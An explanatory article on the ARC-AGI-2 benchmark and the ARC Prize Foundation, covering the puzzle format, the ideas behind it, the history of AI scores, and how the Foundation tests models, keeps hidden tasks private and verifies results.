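# ARC-AGI-2 and the ARC Prize: how frontier AI scores have been measured and how they have changed

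## What are ARC-AGI-2 and the ARC Prize?

ARC-AGI-2 is a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems for comparing AI systems. The problems are puzzles about small grids of coloured squares. The solver studies a few worked examples, finds the rule behind them and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released ARC-AGI-2 on 24 March 2025 as the successor to ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark from 2019. ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, and AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can pick up new skills as broadly as a person can.

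People without special training can solve these puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) reported at the launch that at least two people had solved each one in two attempts or fewer. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the technical paper that followed in May, reported a top AI score of 3%. That gap has since closed. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams in the Foundation's open competition had passed 85% on its most closely guarded puzzles, with a top score of 91.25%.

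### The task format

Each puzzle, or task, starts with a few example pairs of grids, typically three. Each pair shows an input and the output that a hidden rule makes from it. The solver then has to build the output for one or more test inputs. Grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30, and every cell holds one of ten symbols. People see the symbols as colours, while a program receives lists of digits from 0 to 9. Of the candidate tasks the Foundation tested on volunteers, 68% had one test input and 29% had two.

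Here is an invented task, far easier than the real ones. It has three examples, each with a black 3 by 3 input grid that has one coloured cell in the top row. In the first, the cell is red and on the left, and the output shows the whole left column in red. In the second, a blue cell in the middle becomes a blue middle column. In the third, a green cell on the right becomes a green right column. The test input is a black 5 by 5 grid with one yellow cell in the top row, second from the left.

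An answer to an ARC-AGI-2 task is correct only if every cell matches, according to ARC Prize's dataset page, *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*. Suppose the right answer is a 5 by 5 grid with its second column yellow, and a system colors only three cells of that column. It gets 23 of the 25 cells right but scores zero, the same as a blank grid. A 3 by 3 answer would also fail, because the system must choose the output's height and width. Some developers track the share of correct cells while they work to see how close a failing system has come, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*.

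The three-cell line is an understandable mistake, though. Every example grid was three cells high, so "draw a line of three" fits the evidence as well as "draw a line to the bottom edge". This is one reason solvers get more than one try. The original 2019 rules allowed three, to cover slight ambiguities and slips in entering the answer. People and AI systems now get two attempts for each test input (an outdated sentence on the dataset's page still gives the number as three). A solver who can't decide between the two readings of the yellow line can submit both and pass. A task with two test inputs counts as solved only if both outputs are right.

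### Fluid intelligence and core knowledge

The format comes from an argument about what an intelligence test should measure. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) objected to the habit of judging AI by its skill at a particular task, such as chess or a video game. Developers can raise a program's score by writing enough knowledge into it, or by giving it unlimited training data, without making it any better at handling something new. A person has to learn chess, so playing it well is evidence of a general ability to learn, whereas a chess program's skill may reflect the intelligence of the people who wrote it.

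François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. By this definition, if two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither could have known about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. Psychologists make a related distinction between crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills someone already has, and fluid intelligence, the ability to work out something unfamiliar. Chollet designed the ARC puzzles to test only fluid intelligence, so each task has its own rule and only a few examples, and neither the system nor its developers are supposed to have seen the evaluation tasks beforehand.

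No test can do without prior knowledge altogether, so Chollet tried to list what this one assumes. The list follows a theory in developmental psychology, Core Knowledge, which holds that humans come equipped with a few basic systems for making sense of the world. There are four:

- Objects: things hold together, persist when something hides them, and affect each other by contact. In a grid, touching cells of one colour usually form an object.
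- Agents and goals: some things act with a purpose. A pair of grids can look like the start and end of a purposeful process, such as a line finding its way around obstacles.
- Number: counting, comparing and simple arithmetic, with quantities below about ten.
- Geometry: lines, symmetry, rotation, inside and outside.

The tasks contain no words, arrows or pictures of real objects, because people have to learn what those mean. Chollet was fairly tentative about his list and acknowledged that psychologists had not settled exactly which knowledge is innate.

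A high score is evidence of fluid intelligence only to the extent that the solver came to the puzzles unprepared, which the percentage doesn't show. The percentage also leaves out efficiency, which was central to Chollet's 2019 definition. *ARC-AGI-2*, ARC Prize's overview of the benchmark, therefore pairs each score with a cost, arguing that a brute-force search with unlimited resources would eventually solve everything. But money spent per puzzle is not quite the efficiency Chollet defined, which was about how much prior knowledge and practice a system needs. The 2019 paper mentions computational efficiency only as something one might add.

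### ARC-AGI-1 from 2019 to 2024

Top scores on the original benchmark hardly rose in its first four years. The first public competition, in 2020, ended with a top score of 20%. The winning program used brute-force search, trying candidate rules until one fitted the examples. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) report in *ARC Prize 2024* that no entry based on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, scored above 1% in 2020.

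Language models did little better at first. These are neural networks that learn from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, and they answer questions by continuing the text. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and its GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, after developers had scaled such models up by a factor of more than 10,000. The best score from any method in early 2024 was about 34%.

The ARC Prize 2024 competition then offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85%, but no team did. MindsAI scored highest, at 55.5%, but chose not to publish its code and so could not win a prize. The best eligible entry, from the ARChitects, reached 53.5%. Both teams relied on test-time training, which means adjusting a model's weights on each puzzle's examples before answering it.

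The next jump in scores came from a reasoning model, which is a language model trained further to write out a long chain of working before it answers, often with a setting for how much effort to spend. In December 2024 OpenAI let the Foundation test a preview of its reasoning model o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports scores of 75.7% and 87.5%. The system produced six sample answers to each puzzle for the lower score and 1,024 for the higher one. The higher-scoring run used about 57 million tokens (fragments of words) per puzzle.

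The cost of achieving these scores is uncertain. The May 2025 technical paper gives estimates of $200 per task for the lower score and $20,000 for the higher. ARC Prize's post now lists $26 and $4,560, after the Foundation recalculated the costs in December 2025 using the price of o3-pro, a later OpenAI model. Both pairs of figures are estimates, not amounts that anyone paid at a published rate. By comparison, the Foundation had found that it could pay a person about $5 to solve a task.

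There are other reasons to be careful with the 88%. OpenAI had trained the preview on three quarters of the public training puzzles, and when the results came out the Foundation had not tested a version without that training. The competition scores also come from a different hidden set of 100 tasks. The o3 that customers got in April 2025 was a different model that used less computing power. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium effort on ARC-AGI-1, and stayed below 3% on ARC-AGI-2. So the preview showed what was possible with a very large budget, well before anyone could buy that performance. Reasoning models have since caught up, and *PotARCin* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-1 as nearly saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the top to tell good systems apart.

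### The ARC-AGI-2 task sets

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format and made the puzzles harder, largely by combining several rules in one task. It comes in four parts.

| Set | Tasks | Who sees the tasks | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 1,000 | Anyone | Teaching systems the format and core knowledge |
| Public Evaluation set | 120 | Anyone | Developers' own tests |
| Semi-Private set | 120 | Unpublished, but companies' servers receive the tasks during testing | Scoring commercial models; provisional standings in the competition |
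| Private set | 120 | Unpublished, and no outside company receives the tasks | Final ranking in the competition |

Sources disagree about the size of the training set, given in the first row. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) lists 400 tasks "imported from ARC-AGI-1". The dataset's page lists 1,000, a mixture of ARC-AGI-1 tasks and new ones, and Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* also counts 1,000 training tasks out of 1,360 overall. The dataset's page should be the most reliable source because it distributes the files. The figure of 400 was probably carried over from ARC-AGI-1, whose training set had exactly 400 tasks.

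The puzzles in the Semi-private set are unpublished but not completely secret. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't hand over their models, so the Foundation has to send each puzzle over the internet to a company's computers to test its model. This makes it less certain that future models won't have trained on the puzzles. The Private set avoids this risk because its puzzles are only used to test programs running offline.

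The Foundation used its trials with volunteers to divide tasks among the three evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differs by no more than about one percentage point between them. A system should therefore score about the same on all three. If it does much better on the public tasks, someone has probably fitted it to them. The Foundation did not balance the training tasks this way, and they range from very easy to very hard.

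### The Foundation and its two measurements

The ARC Prize started in June 2024 as a contest, before the Foundation existed. Its organisers, who six months later called it a "crazy $1M experiment", decided to turn it into a lasting institution. The Foundation now builds the benchmarks, tests commercial models and runs the yearly competition. Some of its money comes from the companies it tests. In November 2025 ARC Prize announced that five AI laboratories would sponsor work on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games that followed in March 2026. It also announced an academic panel to audit the Foundation's testing.

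The Foundation measures AI systems in two ways, which news reports often treat as one. One is the leaderboard on its website, which mostly covers commercial models. The Foundation tests these over the internet on the Semi-Private set and plots each score against the cost per task. The same reasoning model can appear several times, once for each effort setting. According to the notes on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the chart shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run.

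The other is the competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests. Entrants submit their whole program, which runs in a sealed environment with no internet connection, so it can't use a model that runs on a company's servers. In 2025 each program had twelve hours on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors to attempt 240 tasks, the Semi-Private and Private sets together, or three minutes per task. ARC Prize valued the computing for the entire run at about $50. Teams also had to publish their code before learning their final score. The hardware and the time limit were the same in 2026. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports that the team had to prune and compress an open model of 176 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to run it within those limits.

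Frieder's system scored 87.22% on the "public leaderboard", the paper's term for Kaggle's running table of offline entries. Under the 2025 rules, that table showed results on the Semi-Private set. The Foundation has a separate leaderboard for commercial models, which people also call public.

In 2024, when the Kaggle contest and the open leaderboard both still used ARC-AGI-1, a Kaggle entry could use about $10 of computing and an open leaderboard entry up to $10,000. The best scores were still almost identical, at 53.5% for eligible Kaggle entries and 53.6% on the open leaderboard. Chollet and colleagues took this as a sign that beating the benchmark might not need massive computing. Two weeks after they published, the o3 preview scored 22 points higher within the same $10,000 limit.

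## Why was ARC-AGI-2 expected to resist brute force and scale?

The winner of the 2020 competition solved only a fifth of the hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, but a later analysis found that 49% of the tasks had been solved by at least one team. Most of the successful entries used some form of brute-force search, according to the *ARC-AGI-2* paper. The designers saw this as a flaw in the test. If a computer can solve nearly half of the tasks by trying rules until one fits, a rising score may reflect more computing power rather than better reasoning.

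The pooled figure somewhat overstates how well brute force worked. Each entry had three guesses per test input, so a large pool collects some lucky answers, and nobody could have known in advance which entry to trust on which task. Single programs scored lower. Knoop and Chollet (2024) report in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that refined versions of the 2020 approach reached up to 36%. That was still a high score for a method with so little reasoning. When work on ARC-AGI-2 began in late 2021, one goal was to make the new test "less brute-forcible".

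### How program search works

Chollet sketched the basic method in 2019. A programmer writes a small language of grid operations, such as rotating, recolouring and cropping. The computer combines these into candidate programs, runs each one on the example inputs and discards any that gives the wrong output. If several remain, it can prefer the simplest. It then runs the remaining program on the test input.

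In the invented puzzle from earlier, one coloured cell in the top row becomes a full column. Suppose the language has 50 operations, one of which extends every coloured cell down to the bottom edge. The computer tests each operation on the examples, which takes at most 50 tries. Rotating or mirroring the grid fails, but extending the cell reproduces all three example outputs. On the 5 by 5 test grid, the same operation gives the correct answer, a full yellow column.

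If no single operation works, the computer tries all 50 × 50, or 2,500, pairs. Each further step multiplies the number of programs by 50 again. In general, a language with *b* operations has *b*ᵏ programs of *k* steps. The times below are for a computer that can test a million programs per second.

| Steps in the program | Possible programs | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Instant |
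| 2 | 2,500 | Instant |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 6 seconds |
| 6 | 15.6 billion | 4 hours |
| 8 | 39 trillion | 15 months |

Faster hardware only slightly increases the length of the programs that can be searched. A computer a thousand times faster would get through the eight-step programs in about eleven hours, but would need over three years for the ten-step programs.

The 2020 programs had ways to get more out of limited computation. *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning* (Bober-Irizar and Banerjee, 2024) describes the winner, which Johan Sokrates Wind wrote under the name Icecuber. The program had 142 handwritten functions and saved the intermediate grids they produced so that later steps could build on them. If no grid matched the example outputs exactly, it combined several saved grids to get as close as it could. The runner-up had 50 operations and used a genetic algorithm, which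 repeatedly alters and recombines its most promising candidates instead of trying everything. Researchers who re-ran both programs on new puzzles for *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) doubted that this kind of search would ever reach human performance, even with far more operations.

Adding functions to the language can make programs shorter. The line puzzle takes one step if the language has a function for "extend to the edge", but might take five if it doesn't. However, each new function also adds another option at every step. With Icecuber's 142 functions, there are about 407 million possible four-step programs, 65 times as many as with 50 functions.

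A programming language broad enough for every puzzle allows too many programs to search exhaustively. One open-source language for ARC comes with 400 handwritten programs, one for each ARC-AGI-1 training task. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) counts 160 basic functions in it, and *NSA* (2025), which counts 165, reports that the most complex training tasks need up to 60 operations. Choosing any of 160 functions at each of 60 steps gives about 10¹³² programs. Most of these would be nonsense, such as an attempt to rotate a number, but a search that skipped them still couldn't get through a meaningful fraction of the rest.

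Two obvious ways to make puzzles harder for program search were to use rules that take many steps to write down and to use rules so unusual that no programmer has a function ready for them.

### What makes the puzzles harder

The designers did both, mainly by combining simple ideas in new ways. Solving the resulting tasks requires a skill they call compositional generalization, and the *ARC-AGI-2* paper describes four forms of it.

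Many ARC-AGI-1 tasks have a single rule, such as "objects fall down". ARC-AGI-2 tasks often have several rules that apply at once and affect each other. In one task, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed rectangle, resize the coloured shapes and fit each one into the matching hole. A person may see this as a kind of jigsaw. But a search program that checks only for exact matches treats a correct crop without the resizing as no better than an unchanged grid, so partial progress doesn't guide its search.

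Other tasks have steps that depend on earlier steps. In one, the solver places a series of objects, and each object's position and direction depend on where the last one went, so the solver can't place the fifth before the first four. An early mistake also ruins every later step, whether the solver is a language model writing out its answer or a search program.

Some rules depend on context. In one puzzle the solver extracts the shapes and stacks them at one side of the grid, and the colour of a shape's outline determines which side. A chain of operations that treats every grid alike can't express this rule. The program needs a condition, roughly "if the outline is this colour, go left, otherwise go right", and the search has to find the condition as well as the two actions.

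The last form is a symbol whose meaning exists only inside the puzzle. In the paper's example, coloured rectangles with holes act as a key. The solver counts the holes in a shape, finds the rectangle with the same number and paints the shape in that rectangle's colour. Nobody could have memorised this key beforehand. ARC Prize (2025) found that the reasoning models of the time checked for symmetry, tried mirroring and even identified connected elements, but didn't assign meaning to the symbols. The same models could reliably find and apply rules when a puzzle had only one or a few, each applying to the whole grid.

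The grids are also generally larger than in ARC-AGI-1, though the maximum size is still 30 by 30, and each task has more objects and more ideas. A search program takes longer to test each candidate on a larger grid, and a language model has more text to process and more cells to get wrong.

Reviewers then compared the candidate tasks and chose a set so that no single program, in their judgment, would be likely to solve two of them. This makes writing special-purpose functions less rewarding, since a function that solves one puzzle is unlikely to solve another. The Foundation also removed from the evaluation sets every task that anyone had solved in the 2020 contest.

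People could still solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, but more slowly. The tasks took the volunteers 2.7 minutes on average, whereas people could often solve ARC-AGI-1 tasks almost at a glance.

### The first scores

The paper compares seven systems on the Semi-Private sets of both benchmarks, as of 14 May 2025.

| System | Type | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icecuber | Program search, 2020 winner | 17.0% | 1.6% |
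| ARChitects | Test-time training, 2024 winner | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| Claude 3.7 (8K) | Reasoning model | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| o1-pro (low) | Reasoning model | 23.3% | 0.9% |
| o3-mini (high) | Reasoning model | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| o4-mini (medium) | Reasoning model | 41.8% | 2.4% |
| o3 (medium) | Reasoning model | 53.0% | 3.0% |

Every system's score fell to 3.0% or less, whatever its method. The order among them means very little, because each of the 120 tasks is worth about 0.8 percentage points, and the scores from 0.9% to 3.0% therefore represent only one to four tasks. The designers treat anything below 5%, or six tasks, as noise, because a system can get that far with a crude shortcut that happens to fit a few puzzles. They base this threshold on experience, not a statistical derivation, but it seems reasonable because o3-mini at high effort scored 0.0% in ARC Prize's launch table and, two months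 later at the same setting, tied with o3 for the top score.

The scores therefore show that the new test was much harder for every kind of system, but not which kind came closest to solving it. The o3 model beat Icecuber by 36 points on ARC-AGI-1 but by less than two tasks on ARC-AGI-2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmarks, argues that such a consistent drop across different methods points to a shared weakness in compositional reasoning. That may be true, but a test that is too hard for every system will always produce similar scores near zero, even if the systems fail for different reasons.

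The way the designers chose the tasks also made low scores more likely. The Foundation removed the puzzles Icecuber had solved in 2020, though this probably explains only a small part of its fall, since most new puzzles went to the hidden sets. Task selection mattered more for the reasoning models, because ARC Prize had studied where the models of the day went wrong and designed new puzzles around those weaknesses. This is a sensible way to build a hard test, but the first scores partly reflect the weaknesses of one generation of models, which the next might not share.

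### Three kinds of scaling

The launch post summed up its case in the phrase "Scale is Not Enough". An AI company can scale in at least three ways, and a benchmark that resists one might not resist another. The company can train a bigger language model on more text. It can give a model more training in reasoning, for example by rewarding chains of working that lead to correct answers. Or it can use more computing on each puzzle without changing the model, with longer chains of working or more attempts to choose from.

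The case that ARC-AGI-2 would resist scale was strongest for bigger pretrained models. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model without reasoning training, scored 10.3% on ARC-AGI-1 and 0.0% on ARC-AGI-2. Years of growth in such models had also barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet's explanation, in ARC Prize's December 2024 post on o3, was that a language model stores millions of small programs learned from human writing, and a prompt retrieves the one that fits. In this account, a bigger model has more programs to retrieve, but an unfamiliar puzzle requires a new combination of them, which retrieval alone can't supply. Chollet presented this as a mental model, and it doesn't rule out a bigger model being a better starting point for reasoning training.

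There was much less evidence about the effect of further reasoning training. The reasoning models all scored too low on ARC-AGI-2 to distinguish from noise, so nobody could tell whether each generation was getting closer. Recent history should also have made people cautious. In October 2024 Knoop and Chollet wrote that neither o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, nor any other existing approach at the leading companies could beat ARC-AGI-1. Two months later the o3 preview, from the same line of models, scored 87.5% on it. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and said that no amount of extra computing would have got GPT-4 to that result.

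The Foundation's overview of the benchmark, *ARC-AGI-2*, says that progress would need "new test-time adaptation algorithms or novel AI systems". It's hard to know what would count against this claim, because if a later model of the same general type did well after a lot more training, readers could disagree about whether to credit a novel system or scale.

The Foundation was more definite about computing per puzzle, stating that "log-linear scaling is insufficient to beat ARC-AGI-2." In log-linear scaling, each doubling of computing adds roughly the same number of points, so steady gains require exponentially more computing. Knoop and Chollet, who started the prize together, had seen this pattern on ARC-AGI-1. Ryan Greenblatt, who held the top place on the public leaderboard, had GPT-4o write 2,048 candidate programs for each puzzle, checked them against the examples and scored 43%. His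 score rose roughly log-linearly with the number of candidates. Knoop estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take more than 100 million programs per puzzle.

The claim that ARC-AGI-2 would resist brute force was about cost, not about what unlimited search could do. In December 2024, ARC Prize thought o3 could score below 30% on the new benchmark even at high compute. In March 2025, it forecast lower scores for the o3 preview, about 4% at the cheaper setting and potentially 15–20% at the expensive one, which would cost thousands of dollars per task. It based these estimates on the ARC-AGI-1 tasks it had carried over to the new benchmark.

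A rough calculation shows why that looked discouraging. On ARC-AGI-1, the high-compute setting had used 172 times as much computing as the low-compute one, or between seven and eight doublings. If the ratio were the same on ARC-AGI-2, a rise from 4% to 20% would mean about two points per doubling. Getting from 20% to the 85% target would then take another thirty doublings, or about a billion times as much computing. But a straight line through two guesses is a poor guide, and because test scores often rise slowly at first and then quickly, this estimate may be far too pessimistic.

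The forecast was also difficult to check on the released version of o3. ARC Prize ran that model at high effort in April 2025 but omitted the run from the leaderboard, as the model returned answers for only 15 of the 120 tasks. That left only the low and medium settings, which scored 1.9% at $1.22 per task and 2.9% at $2.52 per task, a difference of about one task.

Commercial models eventually reached high scores, but the kind of scaling responsible is still disputed. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, attributes the scores to spending on each puzzle. It notes that commercial models reached 85% at $7–14 per task, while the best systems under the competition's limits reached only 16–24%. The 2025 winner, at the top of that range, cost $0.20 per task according to ARC Prize. But offline entries have since passed 85% on the same hardware and within the same twelve hours,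 so heavy spending per puzzle can't be the whole explanation. The competition doesn't limit the computing used to train a model beforehand.

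## How is a score produced and verified?

The Foundation's rules for testing commercial models, which run on the companies' own servers, are in ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*.

### From release to leaderboard

The Foundation chooses which models to test, so a company can't simply enter its own. A commercial provider must normally have revenue of more than $10 million a month. The reasoning is that a company with so many customers needs a model that is good at many things, so it has less reason to tune one for these puzzles. This safeguard is fairly weak, since ARC Prize has itself observed that organisations like to announce ARC scores at product launches.

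For each model it picks, the Foundation writes a short public configuration file that lists the model's name, effort levels and token limits. The testing program is also public, so anyone who can pay for the model can run the same test on the Public Evaluation set.

The program sends the model a task, and the model sends back an answer grid. The model can't search the web or write and run code to check a guess. ARC Prize rules out web search because it could leak the hidden puzzles. If ARC Prize allowed a tool in a future test, the configuration file would have to declare it.

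The Foundation often repeats the test at several effort levels. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a thread from 1 June, includes these results for Claude Opus 4.8 on the two grid benchmarks.

| Effort | ARC-AGI-1 | Cost per task | ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 88.0% | $0.67 | 62.22% | $1.68 |
| Medium | 91.5% | $0.91 | 71.67% | $2.39 |
| High | 92.0% | $1.04 | 72.08% | $2.74 |
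| Max | 92.5% | $2.33 | No score | No cost given |

Each score comes from a single run, so a repeat could come out somewhat higher or lower. Some scores don't correspond to a whole number of tasks, such as 72.08%, which is 86.5 of 120. So the leaderboard apparently gives half credit when a model gets one of a task's two test outputs right, which is slightly more generous than counting a task only when every output is right.

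The costs are based on the model's retail price, usually set per million tokens. For example, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the base price of Claude Fable 5.1, a later Anthropic model, as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If that model read 6,000 tokens for a task and wrote 40,000, the input would cost 6 cents and the output $2.00. Higher effort costs more because the model writes more. Retail price doesn't directly measure computing, so if a company halves its price, its model's position on the chart improves even though the model works the same way.

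A run may cost at most $10,000, or about $83 per task for 120 tasks. Opus 4.8 at high effort cost only about $330 for the whole set, so the cap hardly matters for such a model. The same model went over $10,000 on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, but the Foundation published the score and said it would set a hard limit for each game in future.

The Foundation must publish its results within 30 days of a model's release if it tested the model beforehand, or within 30 days of the end of testing if the model was already public. ARC Prize can finish much sooner, but a rushed test can be incomplete. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), a results page dated 24 July, explains that the testing window was too short to run ARC-AGI-3 at more than one effort level.

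The same page shows the model's scores on the hidden tasks and whether it passed or failed each public one. The Foundation also posts the model's answers to the public tasks, with the time and cost of each, on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. Outsiders can therefore study how a model went wrong on a public task, but they see only the overall percentage for the hidden ones.

### Unfinished runs

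The Foundation reported no ARC-AGI-2 score for Opus 4.8 at max effort because requests to Anthropic's servers kept timing out and the run never finished. Opus 4.8 had completed ARC-AGI-1 at the same setting without this problem.

This seems to conflict with a note on ARC Prize's leaderboard that any tasks a model leaves unanswered count as incorrect. The testing policy makes an exception for technical faults. If timeouts persist after repeated attempts, the Foundation may omit an effort level, but it must announce this and explain why. It had also left out the incomplete run of o3 at high effort in 2025.

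The choice can make a large difference. Suppose a model finishes 100 of 120 tasks and gets 80 right. Counting the missing 20 as wrong gives 67%, while ignoring them gives 80%. The higher figure is probably too high, because a model is most likely to time out on the puzzles it works on longest, which tend to be hard. Publishing no score avoids both errors. It also spares the company a low score for a setting that didn't work reliably, although a paying customer might have run into the same timeouts.

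Leaderboard results marked "preview" are unofficial and may come from incomplete tests. One ARC-AGI-2 score is an estimate from partial results, and some costs are provisional because the Foundation used the price of a related model.

### Keeping the hidden tasks hidden

Every provider must agree not to store the Foundation's requests or the model's answers after responding (zero data retention). The Foundation also signs confidentiality agreements where they apply. It acknowledges that tasks may still leak over time, since it can't monitor what happens on another company's servers.

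The Foundation also sends out the same 120 tasks repeatedly. Between 9 June and 20 November 2026, ARC Prize's running list of scores, *Results*, has 38 entries with an ARC-AGI-2 score, covering models from 14 developers. Some entries cover several models or effort levels. When a developer releases a model's weights but doesn't offer the model as an online service, the Foundation uses another company's servers, so the number of companies that have received the tasks differs slightly from the number of developers.

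ARC Prize's other main defence is to release a new benchmark roughly every year. This keeps the series useful, but it doesn't protect scores on ARC-AGI-2, whose hidden tasks become more exposed with every test.

The Foundation checks for leaks by comparing each model's scores on the public and hidden tasks. Models could easily have seen the public tasks in training, so somewhat higher scores on those are normal. If the gap shrinks from one generation of models to the next, the hidden tasks may be leaking too. A shrinking gap is a reasonable warning sign when scores are in the middle of the range, but it is hard to interpret near the top, because two scores approaching 100% must converge whether or not anything has leaked.

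Claude Opus 5 still showed a gap between its public and Semi-Private scores in July 2026. At max effort it passed 114 of the 120 public tasks (95%) and scored 90.4% on the Semi-Private set. At high effort it passed 109 public tasks (91%) and scored 88.3% on the Semi-Private set. The Foundation watches for gaps like these, but they don't establish how much any model has learned about the puzzles in training.

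The Foundation applies a stricter version of this comparison to systems submitted by outside developers. It accepts a new ARC-AGI-2 score only if the public and semi-private results are within 3 percentage points of each other. A system that has memorised public answers should fail. The allowance for ARC-AGI-1 is 10 points because its public tasks are easier than its hidden ones.

The three-point limit amounts to fewer than four tasks, so a legitimate system could exceed it by bad luck. Opus 5 at max effort would have exceeded it, with a gap between four and five points. But ARC Prize lists the rule only for outside submissions, so a commercial model with a wider gap keeps its verified score.

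### The Fable 5 case

In June 2026 the Foundation turned down Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 because of its data terms. Anthropic had introduced a policy of keeping the model's prompts and responses for 30 days. From 9 June it applied this even to organisations that already had zero data retention, including those using its models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, so the Foundation couldn't avoid the policy by switching hosts.

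According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the Foundation declined to run its verified tests but said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Storing the tasks for 30 days wouldn't necessarily have put them into training data, but the Foundation would have had to trust everyone with access to the copies, and it can't make a leaked puzzle secret again. It had also required zero retention of everyone else, so an exception would have been hard to defend.

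Anthropic relaxed its terms on 1 September. The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* reports that the company acknowledged the 30-day rule had made Fable 5 hard for many businesses to adopt, especially regulated ones. Anthropic planned to introduce a system later that autumn that would store the data on infrastructure the customer controls. According to Axios, Anthropic believed this could protect customers as well as zero retention does while still letting the company police malicious use. In the meantime, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. The Rundown AI suggested that these changes might allow evaluations that the old terms had blocked.

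ARC Prize did eventually score Fable 5, and by late November listed it at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. Its successors, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, scored 90.0% and 93.8% on ARC-AGI-2. The list dates the Fable 5 entry to 9 June, the model's launch day, so the date doesn't show when the Foundation ran the test. The list also doesn't give the terms of the test. The Foundation's policy still requires zero retention from every provider, so the most likely explanation is that it accepted Anthropic's September offer.

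### How the rules changed

The Foundation has become stricter about hidden tasks since 2024. That year, its public leaderboard ranked systems by their scores on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and used a new semi-private set to check those scores. The first results, in ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard*, showed why the check was needed.

| System | Public tasks | Semi-private tasks |
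|---|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's program, using GPT-4o | 42% | 43% |
| Icecuber, the 2020 winner | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% |
| GPT-4o alone | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% |

Icecuber's score fell by more than half, and it would have failed verification under today's 10-point rule. ARC Prize couldn't tell how much of the general drop came from easier public tasks, from systems fitted too closely to those tasks, or from chance. Some language models had probably also seen the public answers, which were available on GitHub, a code-sharing site included in their training data. The organisers promised to balance the difficulty of the sets in a future version, and did so in ARC-AGI-2. The main leaderboard now uses the semi-private scores.

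By late 2025 the larger problem was that companies were announcing their own scores. According to ARC Prize, startups also used these scores to raise money. Self-reported scores can come from different tasks or prompts, so even two honest scores may not be comparable. In November 2025 the Foundation started ARC Prize Verified, a programme that counts a score as verified only if the Foundation obtained it on its hidden tasks. The system's makers can then display a badge next to the score.

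The two kinds of score are easy to confuse. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that Poetiq, a company that builds software around other firms' models, reached 75% on ARC-AGI-2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, above an average of 60% for human test-takers. At that point the system had not gone through the official test on the semi-private tasks. The result may well have been sound, but a reader who saw only the 75% could not tell that it was provisional.

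The Foundation now lists such results separately, on the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Anyone can submit an entry if their method is general and reproducible, and the leaderboard shows which set of tasks each score comes from. The Foundation reviews entries lightly but doesn't normally check the scores. In April 2026 the company Noemon reported 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 for a system that used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has a verified score of 92.5% too, but the two aren't comparable because Noemon's entry lists the public training set, not the hidden tasks. The leaderboard also includes some verified results, such as the 29.4% that the developer Jeremy Berman's program scored on the Semi-Private set in September 2025.

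An exceptional community entry can move up to the verified leaderboard. The entrants must publish the complete solution, not just model weights, and make it start with one click on Kaggle. The solution can use rented computers elsewhere, but a run must take no more than 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000. The Foundation reads the code to make sure it doesn't record the puzzles or send them to an unknown service, then swaps in the hidden tasks and runs it. It reimburses up to $2,500 of the costs for a new high score. The board chooses which claims to pursue and can ask the academic panel for a second opinion.

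### Funding and independence

The Foundation takes donations from AI companies and publishes scores that those companies use in their marketing. The companies may also give it free use of their models, which saves it money on testing. It needs their cooperation to test a model before release, so a company can affect how much time the Foundation has for testing.

ARC Prize has rules to limit conflicts of interest. It publishes the names of all its donors. Sponsors get no access to the hidden tasks and no say over what ARC Prize tests, how it tests or when it publishes, and they can't ask it to hold back a bad result. Board members and staff must disclose any shares they hold in a company, advisory roles there, and past or pending jobs there. Anyone with such an interest must stay out of decisions about testing that company's models or publishing their results.

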